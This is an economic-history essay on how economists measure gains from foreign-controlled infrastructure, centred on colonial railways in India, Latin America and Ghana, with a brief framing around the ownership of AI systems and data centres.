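# Foreign-controlled infrastructure in economic history and the distribution of gains from AI

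## How economists measure who gains from infrastructure

Foreign-controlled infrastructure means railways, ports, power grids, telephone networks and similar works that a state or firm from one country owns or runs in another. Many poorer countries got their first railways this way. Colonial governments built some of them, and private companies built or ran others under concessions, contracts in which a state gives a company the right to build or run something for a set period. Either way, the host country, where the infrastructure stood, came under some external control because outsiders decided where the lines went, how much to charge and whom to serve.

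Economists and historians have long argued over how much foreign-controlled infrastructure benefited the people who lived with it. Part of the argument is about income, meaning how much of the value a railway or port created went to local people and how much left the country. The rest is about learning, meaning whether any local people became able to run, repair or build the infrastructure. A country can do well on income and badly on learning if, for example, its government taxes a foreign-run port heavily but trains no engineers of its own.

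The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence (AI). A few firms, most of them American or Chinese, own the leading systems. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Fortune reported in October 2026, in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...", that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, which includes other building work besides data centres. Most countries will probably use AI that foreign firms own, and some will also host the data centres. Economists can measure the outcomes of railways, but whether those are a good guide to AI is a matter of inference.

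### Who can gain

Five groups can gain money from a new railway, port or power line. Users gain when it carries goods or supplies electricity more cheaply than what they used before. Owners take the profits. Workers gain the difference between their wages and what they could earn elsewhere, and local suppliers gain by selling timber, coal or food to the company. The host state collects taxes and sometimes fees. Under foreign ownership, profits are the most obvious gain to leave the country, but the other gains can leave too. A port's heaviest users may be foreign trading houses, and a colonial treasury may spend its tax receipts outside the colony.

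A sixth gain is local capability, meaning the skills, firms and institutions that let people in the host country run, adapt or build the technology themselves. Some of it arrives as a spillover, a benefit to local people or firms that the owner does not capture. For example, a mechanic learns the trade in the railway workshop, then leaves and opens a repair shop. Local capability may take decades to appear, and may never appear if the operation is an enclave, with few links to local workers, suppliers or customers. National accounts don't record it, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence, such as who held the skilled posts or whether local firms later made the parts. The word "extraction" fits the worst cases, where most of the value goes to outside owners and little local income or capability remains.

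Owners of infrastructure do not automatically get the largest share of the gains. According to Crafts (2004), *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*, investment in British railways returned about 15 percent a year to society as a whole but only about 5 percent to investors. Users received most of the difference, which Crafts attributes to competition. Rival companies served all the major routes between cities, and coastal ships still carried almost 60 percent of the country's domestic freight, measured in ton-miles, as late as 1910. A foreign company with the only railway into a roadless interior faces much less competition, so one would expect it to keep more of the gains, but this has to be checked case by case.

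### GDP and GNI

The quickest way to see income leaving a country is to compare its gross domestic product (GDP) with its gross national income (GNI). GDP counts income produced inside the country, whoever receives it, while GNI counts income that residents receive and so leaves out profits that belong to foreigners.

In a hypothetical example, a foreign company opens a railway and earns 100 million a year from freight. It pays 45 million in wages to local workers, 15 million to local firms for timber and repairs, and 10 million in tax, which leaves a profit of 30 million. If we assume for simplicity that the workers and suppliers had no other work and that nobody bought anything from abroad, GDP rises by 100 million and GNI by 70 million.

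Now suppose the company keeps 20 million of its profit in the country and lays more track. GNI still rises by only 70 million, because statisticians treat profits that a foreign-owned firm retains as if the firm had sent them to its owners and the owners had reinvested them, according to *Reinvested earnings on foreign direct investment*, a definition from INSEE, France's statistics office. The rule makes sense because the foreigners own the new track. But GNI alone doesn't show whether a company sends its profits home or builds a second line, and local workers would much prefer the second line.

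A different rule makes the local gain look too large. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) writes the manual that countries follow when they record cross-border income. *Earned Income Account*, a draft chapter of that manual, counts staff whom a parent company sends to a foreign affiliate for a year or more as residents of the country where they work. If 15 million of the invented railway's wages went to foreign engineers on three-year postings, GNI would not change, although little of that money might reach anyone born in the country.

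Ireland, which hosts many multinational companies, has an unusually wide gap between GDP and GNI. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) put GDP in 2025 at €606.7 billion in 2024 prices, up 8.0 percent in a year, and GNI at €432.4 billion, up 0.9 percent. The CSO's *GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025 driven by multinational-dominated sectors* (2026) reports that those sectors grew by 14.5 percent and domestic ones by 2.2 percent. The CSO also publishes a modified version of GNI, called GNI*, which strips out more of the effects of globalisation and grew by 4.7 percent.

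Ireland may still have gained from hosting the firms. According to the CSO, what remains in GNI is largely wages, taxes and the profits of Irish-owned businesses. Foreign companies pay some of those wages and taxes. Judging whether Ireland gained overall would require knowing what its GNI would have been without these companies, which national accounts don't measure.

### Social saving

Robert Fogel, an American economic historian, faced the same difficulty in the 1960s with American railroads. Everybody used them, and many historians took this as proof that the economy could not have grown without them. Fogel asked what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places by the next best means. The difference is the social saving:

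$$\text{social saving} = (\text{old price} - \text{new price}) \times \text{quantity carried}$$

The social saving from a railway is the fall in price multiplied by the traffic after the railway opens. *Social savings* (Leunig 2010) gives the example of a million people getting something for $8 that used to cost $10, which is a social saving of $2 million.

The formula overstates the gain whenever people buy more because the price has fallen. Suppose merchants ship 100 tons by ox cart at $10 a ton, and the railway then offers $2 and carries 1,000 tons. The social saving is $8 times 1,000, or $8,000. But nobody would have paid $10 to move the additional 900 tons. The first 100 tons save $8 each, or $800 in total. Shipping each additional ton was worth between $2 and $10 to the merchant, so if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the average gain on those tons is $4 and the total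 is $3,600. The true gain is then $4,400, a little over half the social saving.

The further the price falls, the more the social saving overstates the true gain. Leunig calculates the difference for the case in which each 1 percent cut in price brings roughly 1 percent more traffic. The true gain is 95 percent of the social saving after a 10 percent price cut, 69 percent if the price halves, and 26 percent if it falls to a tenth. For British passenger railways in 1912, Leunig (2006), in *Time is money*, put the social saving at 14 percent of national income and the gain to users, allowing for how demand responds to price, at 6 percent.

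Fogel deliberately estimated an upper limit on the gain from railroads. For American rail freight in 1890, that limit was no more than 4.7 percent of national product, low enough to make his case that railroads were not indispensable. An upper limit is much less useful when it is high, as it tends to be where the only alternative to rail was a cart or a human porter.

Historians rarely have data on costs, so they use prices. Critics of Fogel objected that a price cut without a cost cut only moves money from producers to consumers and leaves society no richer. That is right when both live in the same country, but if the producer is a foreign company and the consumers are local farmers, the host country gains from the transfer. Conversely, a foreign-owned railway can be far cheaper to run than carts but charge almost as much, sending nearly all the saving abroad.

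A country can also gain more from using a technology than from hosting its production. Crafts illustrates this with computers and telecommunications equipment, drawing on estimates by Bayoumi and Haacker for 1996 to 2000. Output of this equipment equalled 31.5 percent of GDP in Malaysia and 0.2 percent in Australia. Productivity gains in making it added 3.31 percentage points a year to Malaysia's GDP growth and almost nothing to Australia's. Yet domestic buyers benefited slightly more from falling prices in Australia, by 0.25 points a year, than in Malaysia, by 0.21. Malaysia exported most of what it made, so the falling prices mainly helped customers abroad.

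Social saving does not measure local capability. It compares the cost of moving one fixed bundle of shipments under two technologies, so a country that trained a thousand engineers can have the same figure as one that trained none. Leunig similarly criticizes it for leaving out structural change, such as the movement of workers from farms to industry.

### Four research designs

More recent work mostly compares places within one country. This is difficult because planners do not choose railway routes at random. If they favour districts that are already growing, those districts will look better off afterwards even if the railways had no effect. Economists have four main ways of dealing with this.

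Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to compare places before and after some of them are connected to infrastructure. Suppose income rises from 100 to 130 in a district that gets a railway, and from 80 to 100 in one that doesn't. The first gained 30 and the second gained 20, so the researcher credits the railway with the remaining 10. The method handles permanent differences between districts, such as better soil, well because it compares each district with its own past. It assumes that without the railway, income in both districts would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe directly. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) calls this the parallel trends assumption.

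In *Railroads of the Raj*, Donaldson (2018) applied this comparison to 192 districts of colonial India between 1870 and 1930 and found that real agricultural income rose by about 16 percent when the railway arrived. The older social saving method gives 11.2 percent of agricultural income for the same network, which is within the margin of error of Donaldson's estimate.

Comparing districts with and without a railway can mislead about who gained in two ways. First, it counts displaced income twice. If a railway creates 10 of new income in one district and pulls 5 away from its neighbour, the connected district gains 15 and the neighbour loses 5, so the comparison gives 20, double the true gain. Donaldson reported in an earlier version of his Indian study that railways harmed neighbouring regions without access. Second, the comparison misses any effect that is the same in every district, such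 as income lost to a nationwide tax that pays foreign shareholders. Donaldson's measure, the value of crops per acre, also doesn't show how cultivators, landlords and tax collectors split the harvest.

**Placebo lines** are railways that were planned but never built. If planners were choosing places that would have grown anyway, districts along the unbuilt lines should have prospered too. Donaldson traced over 40,000 km of these lines and grouped them by whether they were dropped after a first proposal, a rough reconnaissance or a full survey. The estimated effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any group. This gives only limited reassurance, because the estimate for the reconnaissance group has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, wide enough to include an effect as large as that of the real railway.

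It also matters why a line was cancelled. A government that drops a route after surveying it has often found that it would be expensive to build, and the hilly places where building is expensive may also differ in other ways. Another of Donaldson's tests avoids much of this problem. In 1868 Viceroy John Lawrence, who headed the government of India, drew up a 30-year programme of lines. A successor cancelled it soon afterwards because railways in general cost too much, a reason that had little to do with the particular districts. The districts on these planned lines show no significant effect either.

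**Instrumental variables.** An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by affecting who gets the infrastructure. Suppose an army wants a railway between two garrison towns. The villages in between get stations because they lie on the route, not because of their prospects. A researcher can then compare them with villages off the route. Donaldson used British military and famine-prevention motives in this way in the earlier paper, *Railroads and the Raj*.

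When the condition holds, the researcher can separate cause from selection even if planners' other motives are unknown. But the instrument may also affect outcomes in other ways. Garrisons buy grain, which raises farm incomes with or without trains, and a district that got its line because of a famine may also have been recovering from that famine. The *Primer* notes that the validity of an instrument is difficult to test, and in some settings impossible, so the reader has to judge the historical argument for it. The result also applies only to places whose access depended on the instrument. The effect of a station on a village that got one because of the army may be a poor guide to its effect on a port that would have had one anyway.

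In a **regression discontinuity** design, the researcher compares places just either side of a boundary. If a company's concession ends at a surveyed line through otherwise uniform land, families living a kilometre inside and a kilometre outside should have much the same soil, climate and distance to market, so the company probably caused any sudden jump in schooling or housing at the line. The researcher can check whether altitude or earlier settlement also jumps there, which would make the comparison less reliable.

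The method can isolate a particular company's effect on people's lives, which the other three seldom can. But it works only near the boundary, and people in the middle of a concession may have fared quite differently. If ambitious people move onto company land for the wages, families there will look better off for reasons unrelated to how the company treated them. If the company's wages also raise pay across the boundary, the gap shrinks and the estimate understates the local gain. Comparisons made a century after the company left raise further doubts, since much else can happen along a boundary in that time.

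## Railways in colonial India, compared with Latin America

British India, which covered today's India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, opened its first passenger railway in 1853. By 1930 it had 67,247 km of line, the fourth-longest network in the world. British companies built the early trunk lines with money from British investors, and the Government of India, the colonial administration that answered to London, chose the routes. Its officials kept unusually detailed records, so economists know more about these railways than about almost any others of the period.

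Historians disagree about why the lines went where they did, which matters for any comparison of districts with and without them. Donaldson puts military motives first, citing an 1853 document in which Lord Dalhousie, then head of the government, stressed how fast trains could move troops. Bogart and Chaudhary (2011), in *Railways in Colonial India*, think commercial prospects mattered more until the 1870s. They cite a railway engineer of the time who wrote that nobody had planned lines mainly for military purposes before the Afghan War of 1878. Merchants in London and Manchester had lobbied for railways to carry raw cotton out and British cloth in. If officials followed the merchants' advice, some of the districts they chose may have been about to prosper anyway.

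### What the railways did for farm income

Before the railways, bullocks carried most inland trade on their backs and covered no more than 30 km a day, while trains could cover 600 km. Donaldson found that real agricultural income rose 16 percent when a railway arrived. Cheaper trade could explain the rise, but so could the movement of workers, money and new techniques by train. To find out how much of the gain came from trade, Donaldson assembled records of harvests, prices and rainfall for 235 districts.

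Nobody recorded the full cost of moving goods, which includes delay, theft and spoilage as well as the freight charge. Donaldson inferred it from the price of salt. People in northern India ate several kinds of salt, each from a single place. Kohat salt, for example, came only from the mine at Kohat. If it sold for 3 rupees a sack near the mine and 5 rupees in a distant town, the cost of transport between them was 2 rupees, because every sack in the town had come from the mine. This method fails for wheat, which farmers grew in many places. A town with enough wheat of its own might import none, and then the price gap could be smaller than the cost of transport.

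Donaldson collected prices for six kinds of salt in 133 northern districts between 1861 and 1930 and worked out the cheapest route from each source in each year. Transport cost about 2.4 times as much per kilometre by road as by rail, and about 2.25 times as much by river. The estimate for coastal shipping, 6.2 times the cost of rail, is harder to believe. Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán (2024), in *The growth contribution of colonial Indian railways in comparative perspective*, object that ships were always cheaper than carts, and that the salt data leave out most of India's coastal districts. Salt prices also can't be used to separate the effects of trains and the telegraph, whose wires followed the track and may have brought merchants news of prices.

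Andrabi and Kuehlwein, whose study Bogart and Chaudhary describe, find a smaller effect on prices. Gaps in wheat and rice prices between major Indian cities fell by 60 percent from the 1860s to the 1900s, and they estimate that railways explain only 20 percent of that fall. Bogart and Chaudhary side with Donaldson because they think the salt method measures trade costs more precisely. They add that neither study uses the freight rates that railways actually charged on each route. Without those rates, it is hard to tell how much of the saving the railways kept.

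Cheaper transport brought more trade. Using shipments of 15 commodities between 47 regions from 1882 to 1920, Donaldson found that each 1 percent cut in rail-equivalent distance went with about 1.6 percent more trade. The estimate assumes that what held for salt also held for crops. Donaldson found no significant difference in how heavy or high-value goods responded, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

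The next task was to turn trade into income, and for this Donaldson built a model. Each district has land that suits some crops better than others, and its people buy each crop wherever it is cheapest after transport costs. A new railway line changes prices in every district at once, so its effects are very hard to follow one by one. But in the model they all come down to a single number for each district, the share of its spending that goes on its own produce. With only one type of crop, the result is

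$$W = c\left(\frac{A}{\pi}\right)^{1/\theta}$$

where $W$ is real income per acre, $c$ is a constant, $A$ is the productivity of the district's own land, and $\pi$ is the share of spending on local produce. The last term, $\theta$, is higher when productivity varies less, which leaves districts with less to gain from trading with each other.

A district without any trade has a $\pi$ of 1. If a railway lowers $\pi$ to 0.8, income rises by 5.7 percent when $\theta$ is 4 and by 2.8 percent when $\theta$ is 8. Donaldson's estimates of $\theta$ averaged 7.8 across crops. The intuition is that people buy from outside only when it is cheaper, so the more they buy from outside, the more they must be gaining.

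No record exists of how much each district bought from itself ($\pi$), so Donaldson calculated it from the model and added it to the comparison of districts with and without railways. If railways had raised income only through trade, their estimated effect should then have fallen to zero. It fell by a little over half, so cheaper trade seems to explain about half of the gain.

Even that may be too high. In Donaldson's estimate, income responds to the local share of spending about 1.6 times as strongly as it should in theory. If we use the theoretical response instead, the same figures imply that trade explains about a third of the gain. Either way, much of the benefit came through channels that the model leaves out.

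The 16 percent estimate is more secure, since the placebo lines showed no such gain. One set of those lines also addresses the concern that flat land is both cheap to build on and good to farm, which could bias the estimate. In 1848 India's chief engineer, Major Kennedy, proposed a network that would keep costs down by following rivers and coasts, but the government chose straighter routes. When Donaldson allowed districts on Kennedy's routes to follow a different trend from the rest, the estimated effect of the real railways barely changed.

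The study leaves out most of what critics of the railways cared about. It measures only farm income, and agriculture was about 66 percent of the economy in 1900, so it misses about a third of Indian income. If trains carrying Manchester cloth put village weavers out of work, their losses would not appear. Donaldson's model also has no railway owners. It treats the cost of transport as if part of each cargo melted away on the journey, so no company earns a profit that could go to shareholders in London.

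### The 5 percent guarantee

The early railway companies raised almost all their money by selling shares, and more than 90 percent of their shareholders were British. To attract investors, the Government of India gave the companies free land and guaranteed a return of 5 percent a year on their capital. If a company had spent £1 million and earned £20,000 in a year after running costs, the government paid it another £30,000 and recorded that sum as a debt. If the company later earned £70,000 in a year, it kept the first £50,000 and half of the rest, and the other £10,000 went towards the debt. After the company had repaid everything, it kept all its profits.

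This put most of the risk on Indian taxpayers, and the early results were bad. According to Bogart and Chaudhary, the first lines cost almost £20,000 a mile, against an initial estimate of £12,000. Traffic grew slowly, and earnings after running costs rose from less than 0.9 percent of capital in 1860 to only 3 percent in 1869. By then the government had paid out almost £30 million under the guarantee. The payments in 1869 alone, £1.72 million, equalled a fifth of the government's spending on public works (Bogart and Chaudhary 2015, *Off the Rails*). The contracts also fixed the exchange rate at 22 pence to the rupee when the rupee was worth no more than 20, which added about 10 percent to what the companies received.

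The government did not get all its loans back. In 1869 the Secretary of State for India, the British cabinet minister in charge of the colony, cancelled the debts of three large companies in return for half of their future profits above 5 percent. He also gave up the right to buy them out after 25 years. He had not consulted the Government of India, which objected that the companies were just starting to earn more than 5 percent.

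Colonial officials were among the harshest critics of the guarantee. Samuel Laing, who ran the government's finances, complained that companies sure of their dividend had too little reason to limit spending. One company spent £52,000 on iron sleepers, the beams under the rails, when treated timber would have cost about half as much and probably lasted as long.

The case for the guarantee is that the railways might not have been built without it. Indian capital markets were too small to fund them, and the government tried for years, with almost no success, to find investors who would take the risk themselves. It could have borrowed the money, but in the 1860s it paid about 4.6 percent on its own bonds, so the guarantee cost only slightly more. The government's borrowing cost then fell below 4 percent in the mid-1870s and below 3.5 percent in the 1880s, while the old contracts still guaranteed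 5 percent. The state could by then have borrowed cheaply to build new lines itself, but London financiers led by N. M. Rothschild successfully lobbied for another round of guaranteed companies, though at lower rates. I find the first guarantees much easier to defend than the long contracts.

Indian nationalists such as Dadabhai Naoroji and Romesh Dutt made the broader charge that British rule drained India of wealth by sending money to Britain for which Indians got no fair return. Payments to railway shareholders were part of this complaint. Dutt also wrote that railways "did not add to the produce of the land". Donaldson's results contradict that claim, but harvests could have risen even while wealth was being drained to Britain.

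Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán report that the railways took in 617 million rupees in 1912 and spent 302 million on running costs. The difference, 315 million, was about 1.5 percent of GDP. They estimate that passengers and shippers gained about 9 percent of GDP, or roughly 4 percent on the most pessimistic assumption about what carts and boats used to charge. By this rough comparison, India would probably have come out ahead in 1912 even if all the money left after running costs had gone to Britain. However, some of the users who gained were foreign, and the balance must have been much worse in the 1860s, when taxpayers were covering dividends on lines that carried little traffic.

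The drain argument is stronger as a claim about how else the money could have been spent. Critics have long said that the government should have put more into irrigation, since harvests depended on rain and only 12 percent of cultivated land was irrigated in 1885. Comparing districts with and without railways cannot settle this, because neither group received the irrigation that the railway money could have funded.

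### State ownership under colonial rule

The original contracts let the government buy a company only on its 25th or 50th anniversary, at the average market price of its shares over the previous three years. The government used this right every time, starting with the East Indian Railway in 1880 and ending with the Madras Railway in 1908. Its own guarantee had supported the share price, so it presumably paid more for the companies as a result.

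These dates give economists a good way to study how ownership affects performance. Normally a state takes over a railway because it is failing or because it is valuable, and either reason biases a before-and-after comparison of performance. Here the contracts had fixed the possible dates decades earlier, and the government bought all eight companies, so it could not choose when to buy or which companies to buy. Bogart and Chaudhary followed the railways from 1874 to 1912 and used difference-in-differences to compare them with lines that did not change owners.

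Bogart and Chaudhary report in *Regulation, Ownership, and Costs* that running costs fell by 14 percent on average after a takeover. Most of the saving came from labour. For a given length of line, the railways employed about 25 percent fewer people, with cuts among both Indians and Europeans. Accidents did not become more common. The largest savings came 11 to 15 years after the takeover, so the new owners were probably not just skipping repairs.

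In *Off the Rails*, the same two economists found that total factor productivity, the output a railway gets from its combined labour, fuel and capital, did not fall under state ownership. They estimate a long-run effect close to zero, with a margin of error from minus 7 to plus 8 percent. Studies of modern privatizations typically find that private owners are about 20 percent more productive, but this range makes a loss of that size very unlikely here. Costs could fall without productivity rising because the railways now used more capital per worker.

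Bogart and Chaudhary suggest that the private companies were easy to outperform, since the guarantee had already weakened their incentive to cut costs. The colonial state also had no voters to please with jobs or stations. When farmers and merchants asked for the East Indian Railway to be extended into thinly populated areas, officials refused because the extension would not be profitable. The government also badly needed the money from its railways, which by about 1912 brought in some 35 percent of its gross revenue, before running costs.

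It is less clear that Indians gained from the change of owner. It did not noticeably change fares or freight rates, so users gained little, and a quarter of the jobs disappeared. The savings went to the treasury of a government that Indians did not elect. External control continued after the purchase of the companies, since the people who decided where lines went and what to charge still answered to London.

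Users gained from the general rise in productivity on both kinds of railway. Adjusted for inflation, freight charges in 1919 were 21 percent of their 1884 level and passenger fares were 43 percent. Both rose again over the next two decades.

### India beside Latin America and the Cape

Bogart and colleagues used growth accounting to estimate what railways added to the whole Indian economy between 1860 and 1912. This method divides growth in income per person into a part due to more capital and a part due to higher productivity. They then compared India with five other economies that exported mainly farm products and minerals: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Uruguay and the Cape Colony, a British possession in what is now South Africa.

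In 1912 Indian railways carried 25,160 million ton-kilometres of freight at 0.015 rupees per ton-kilometre. Moving each ton-kilometre by the bullocks, carts and boats of the 1850s would have cost 0.201 rupees at 1912 prices. The total difference, known as the social saving, comes to 22.9 percent of GDP, or 8.4 percent after allowing for how demand responds to price. Passenger services add 0.6 percent and the railways' own profits 0.3 percent. Over 52 years, these gains amount to 0.17 percentage points of growth a year. Investment in the railways adds another 0.07 points, assuming the British money would not otherwise have come to India.

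| Economy | Growth due to railways (percentage points a year) | Total growth in GDP per person (% a year) | Rail freight revenue (% of GDP) | Old freight rate as a multiple of the railway rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.9 | 13.3 |
| Brazil | 0.23 | 0.63 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Mexico | 0.29 | 1.63 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Argentina | 0.35 | 2.06 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Cape Colony | 0.37 | 4.06 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
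| Uruguay | 0.07 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

(Bogart and colleagues give Argentina's contribution as 0.35 in their text and 0.34 in their table.)

By this reckoning, railways made Indian income per person 13.5 percent higher in 1912 than it would otherwise have been. They account for 63 percent of India's growth in the period, though largely because there was so little other growth. The estimate is sensitive to the rates assumed for carts and boats. With the lower historical rates that Donaldson cites, the gain from freight falls from 8.4 to 3.3 percent of GDP, which would reduce the railways' yearly contribution to growth to about 0.15 percentage points. Bogart and colleagues think this is too low, because it would mean that Indian road transport was much more efficient than other countries'.

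Railways replaced costlier transport in India than in Argentina or the Cape, but India did not gain more from them, because Indians used them much less in proportion to the size of the economy. Railways cut the price of moving freight by a factor of 13 in India and only 3 in the Cape. But India had just 0.18 km of railway for every thousand people, against 1.55 in the Cape and 4.37 in Argentina. Bogart and colleagues suggest that Indian peasants may also have had less to sell, because their farms were small and their yields low.

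Low wages also reduced the gain from passenger travel. Faster trains save time, and economists value that time by what the traveller could have earned. In the cheapest class, an hour's wage bought about 8 km of travel in India, 11 km in the Cape and 20 km in Argentina. According to an Indian economist of the 1920s, a 50-mile trip cost a farm labourer two days' wages. Passenger services were worth 0.6 percent of GDP to Indian users, compared with 1.9 percent in Argentina and 2.8 percent in the Cape.

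The Cape's lead over India comes mostly from investment, which added 0.16 points a year in the Cape, 0.12 in Argentina and 0.07 in India. Freight explains little of the lead, since it gave users about 8 percent of GDP in both the Cape and India. These figures measure GDP, so they include the return on foreign-owned railway capital. Without the investment part, the contributions are 0.22 in Argentina and Mexico, 0.20 in the Cape, 0.18 in Brazil and 0.17 in India. Excluding investment is only a crude step from GDP towards GNI, since some of the capital was local, but it suggests that residents of these countries gained much more similar amounts than the table implies.

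Bogart and colleagues warn that their method does not show who received the gains. A large part may have gone to foreigners, as owners or as buyers of exports that had become cheaper. Of the five railway systems with usable figures, only India's earned a profit around 1912 after paying for capital. The colonial government was the main beneficiary.

Historians have pressed this point hardest about Mexico. The American historian John Coatsworth estimated in 1979 that Mexico's economy would have been far smaller without railways, and then argued in *Growth Against Development* (1981) that they had done much less for Mexican development. In his account, railways tied the economy more closely to exports and foreign capital, strengthened large landowners, and bought much of their equipment from foreign manufacturers. The figures fit his claim about growth. Before railways, transport in Mexico was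 nearly as expensive as in India, and cheaper freight was worth 11.5 percent of Mexico's GDP to users in 1910.

Newer evidence complicates the second half. *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Railroads on Mexico-US Migration* (Escamilla-Guerrero and Peri, 2026) compares Mexican places with and without railway access, using the cheapest routes between historic cities as an instrumental variable. Railway access made places more urban and more developed. People from places with access also migrated to the United States at four times the rate of people from places without it, typically by way of a railway hub inside Mexico. Many Mexicans evidently used the trains to find better wages elsewhere, and a comparison within Mexico can't show whether the whole country had become too dependent on exports.

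### Schools, cities and locomotives

Railways in India did less to build local capability than to raise income. One reason is that the colonial government spent little on education, which received 1.7 percent of its budget in 1881, compared with 21 percent for railways.

Railways nonetheless led some families to keep their sons in school. In *Railways, Development, and Literacy in India*, Chaudhary and Fenske (2023) compared age groups within the same district that had grown up with a railway for different lengths of time. An extra 17 years of exposure raised literacy modestly, by 0.29 standard deviations. Men's literacy rose, including in English, but the effect on women was too small to distinguish from zero. Enrolment rose in secondary schools but not clearly in primary ones. Many "secondary" schools also ran primary classes for the elite, so some of the increase may have been in those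 classes.

Opportunities in towns seem to have kept people in school. Chaudhary and Fenske found that literacy rose because of growth in towns, service jobs and income outside farming, while higher farm income, the gain Donaldson measured, made no significant difference. Male literacy was still only 11 percent in 1921, up from 6 percent in 1881. A rough calculation published by Chaudhary suggests that building more public schools would have been a cheaper way to raise literacy, though the railways were not built for that purpose.

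Railways helped Indian cities grow a little. *Railways and cities in India* (Fenske, Kala and Wei, 2021) traces the populations of 2,456 towns and cities between 1881 and 1931. In its simplest comparison, a city that came 10 percent closer to a railway grew by about 0.2 percent. Using the cheapest routes between older cities as an instrumental variable raised the estimate to between 1 and 2 percent. Small, isolated cities gained most, which fits the idea that the benefit came from reaching new markets. But India remained mostly rural, with the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000 rising only from 8.7 percent in 1872 to 11.1 percent in 1931.

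The railways themselves could have been the best place to train engineers and managers. They ran large repair workshops, such as the one at Lahore, and by 1913 India's railways were more productive than Argentina's. But Europeans held most of the senior and highly skilled posts, although their share of the workforce peaked at 8 percent in 1869 and was just over 2 percent in 1939. For about seventy years, Indians did most of the work on one of the world's largest railways but had little chance to run it. According to Bogart and Chaudhary, the government began to hire and promote more Indians only in the 1920s, after public anger over the issue.

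The railways also created little Indian industry. Most of the iron and steel came from Britain, and the historian Dietmar Rothermund, cited by Fenske and colleagues, argued that importing engines and coal deprived other Indian industries of a possible stimulus. He was only partly right about coal. The early trains burned British coal and Indian wood, but Indian mines improved and had become the main source of coal by the First World War.

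Locomotives are the clearer example. In a 1965 article, the historian Fritz Lehmann treated the locomotive trade as a case of economic imperialism, because India kept buying most of its engines from British manufacturers until late in colonial rule. Lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, since railway workshops at Ajmer and Jamalpur were building some locomotives by the end of the nineteenth century. Japan also started with British engines, but by the First World War it was making most of its own. Indian workshops never received enough orders to do the same.

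## Colonial railways in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria

Indian merchants could move goods by bullock, but in the forests of the Gold Coast, the British colony that is now Ghana, porters carried goods on their heads, so a railway could improve transport more. In *The Permanent Effects of Transportation Revolutions in Poor Countries* (2016), the economists Rémi Jedwab and Alexander Moradi use the colony to study two questions that the Indian evidence leaves open: what a railway does for a place with very little trade, and whether its effects last after the trains stop running. They report that porters charged 5 shillings to move a ton one mile, while the railway charged 0.4 to 0.6 shillings.

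### Cocoa in Ghana

At those rates, moving one ton 100 miles cost 500 shillings, or £25, by porter and 40 to 60 shillings, or £2 to £3, by train. The train therefore saved £22 to £23 a ton. Suppose cocoa sold at the port for £40 a ton, an invented price. A grower 100 miles inland could keep at most £15 a ton after paying porters, but £37 to £38 after paying the railway. If the price fell to £20, porters would cost more than the cocoa was worth, so nobody would send it that way, but a grower using the railway could still keep £17 to £18.

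The social saving would overstate the gain from this new traffic, but the rates suggest that users gained a great deal. The colonial government, which ran the railway, could have charged nearly as much as the porters and still won the traffic, but it charged about a tenth as much. It is less clear how farmers and merchants shared the saving. Farmers sold to merchants, who could pass on the cheaper freight by paying more for cocoa or keep some of the saving.

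The interests of gold-mining companies and the army, rather than cocoa, determined the route of Ghana's first railway, the Western Line. It ran from the coast through the goldfields to Kumasi, capital of the Ashanti kingdom that Britain had fought. Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi (2017), in *How colonial railroads defined Africa's economic geography*, describe how easily the colony could have built a different line. In 1873 officials planned a line from Cape Coast to Kumasi to carry troops, but they dropped it when the war with the Ashanti ended the next year. Twenty years later Governor Griffith wanted a central line from Saltpond through the palm oil districts. After he retired, his successor, Maxwell, gave in to the mining lobby and built the Western Line instead.

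Maxwell then considered two routes for a second railway, one from Apam and one from Accra, but died on the way to a conference in London about them. Governor Hodgson preferred a line from Accra to Kpong but retired in 1904 before work began. Hodgson's successor, Rodger, built the Eastern Line.

These five unbuilt routes are unusually good placebo lines because the reasons for abandoning them, such as a governor's death or retirement, had nothing to do with the soil along the route. Griffith's line is a partial exception because a lobby defeated it, but the lobby cared about gold rather than farming. Jedwab and Moradi divided Ghana into 2,091 squares, each about 11 km across, and used data from 1891 to 2000 to compare squares near the railways with those near the unbuilt routes.

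Cocoa growing spread along the railways. The crop needed a lot of labour, so people moved in and founded villages, and towns grew around the stations where traders served the villages. African farmers made the colony the world's largest cocoa exporter by 1911, according to Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi's summary, or by 1931, according to the full study. Work on the Eastern Line began only after 1904, so if the colony already led the world in 1911, some of the boom probably started before trains came near many of the farms.

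Some of the growth along the railways was relocation, since labourers who moved to cocoa villages had left other places. But moving farms within the colony could not have made it the world's largest cocoa exporter. Jedwab and Moradi conclude that the railways raised total economic activity in the colonial period as well as changing where it took place. The net gain is harder to estimate because it depends on what the same people and land would otherwise have produced.

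Jedwab and Moradi extended the work to 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The region had about 50 towns of more than 10,000 people at the start of the twentieth century, and almost 3,000 by 2010. Colonial railways strongly predict where the cities were around 1960, when most of these countries became independent. But it is harder to show that railways caused this pattern across a continent than in one colony. Colonial governments had small budgets and expected railways to pay for themselves, so they often built towards good farmland that might have attracted people anyway.

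### Towns that outlasted the trains

Ghana's rail traffic collapsed after 1974. The railways suffered from mismanagement and neglect, and they lost traffic to lorries on new roads that did not always follow the track. The old cocoa trees beside the lines were also yielding less. Even so, in 2000 the railway districts were still more urban and more developed than the rest of the country, and the towns that had grown up with the railway were wealthier than other towns of the same size.

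Economists call this path dependence, the persistence of a pattern after its original cause has gone. Jedwab and Moradi give two reasons for it. The first is sunk investment, since the railway towns already had buildings, schools and hospitals that nobody could move. The second is coordination. People and firms want to be near each other, and many sites would do equally well if everyone agreed on one. Newcomers choose an existing town because they can expect others to go there too.

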